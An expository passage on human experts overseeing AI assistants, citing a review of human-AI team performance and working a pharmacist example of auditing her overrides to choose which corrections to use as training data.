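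If a model is already better than the experts teaching it, continued teaching may make it worse. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Results were poorest for decisions, which resemble rating, while people and AI working together showed gains in creating content. The review suggests a risk for teaching but doesn't establish that it is likely, because few of the people were teaching a model and the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no loss on average.

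It is worth keeping an expert involved even when the assistant is more accurate on average, because it may still fail in the cases that matter most. An assistant may beat a pharmacist on 95 questions in 100 and still miss a lethal drug combination that she would catch. She can also notice when local practice has changed since the assistant was trained. If only models check models, they may miss the same errors. But these arguments don't show that the expert should correct everything she disagrees with.

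A hospital can settle much of this by recording the answers she overrules and having independent experts, with no time limit, decide who was right. Suppose the assistant gets 95 of 100 answers right and she changes eight, correcting three errors and spoiling five good answers. Accuracy falls to 93%, even though she caught most of the errors. If the three errors were dangerous and the five good answers only became wordier or more cautious than necessary, her changes were still worth making. In that case, the team should train only on her corrections of dangerous errors.
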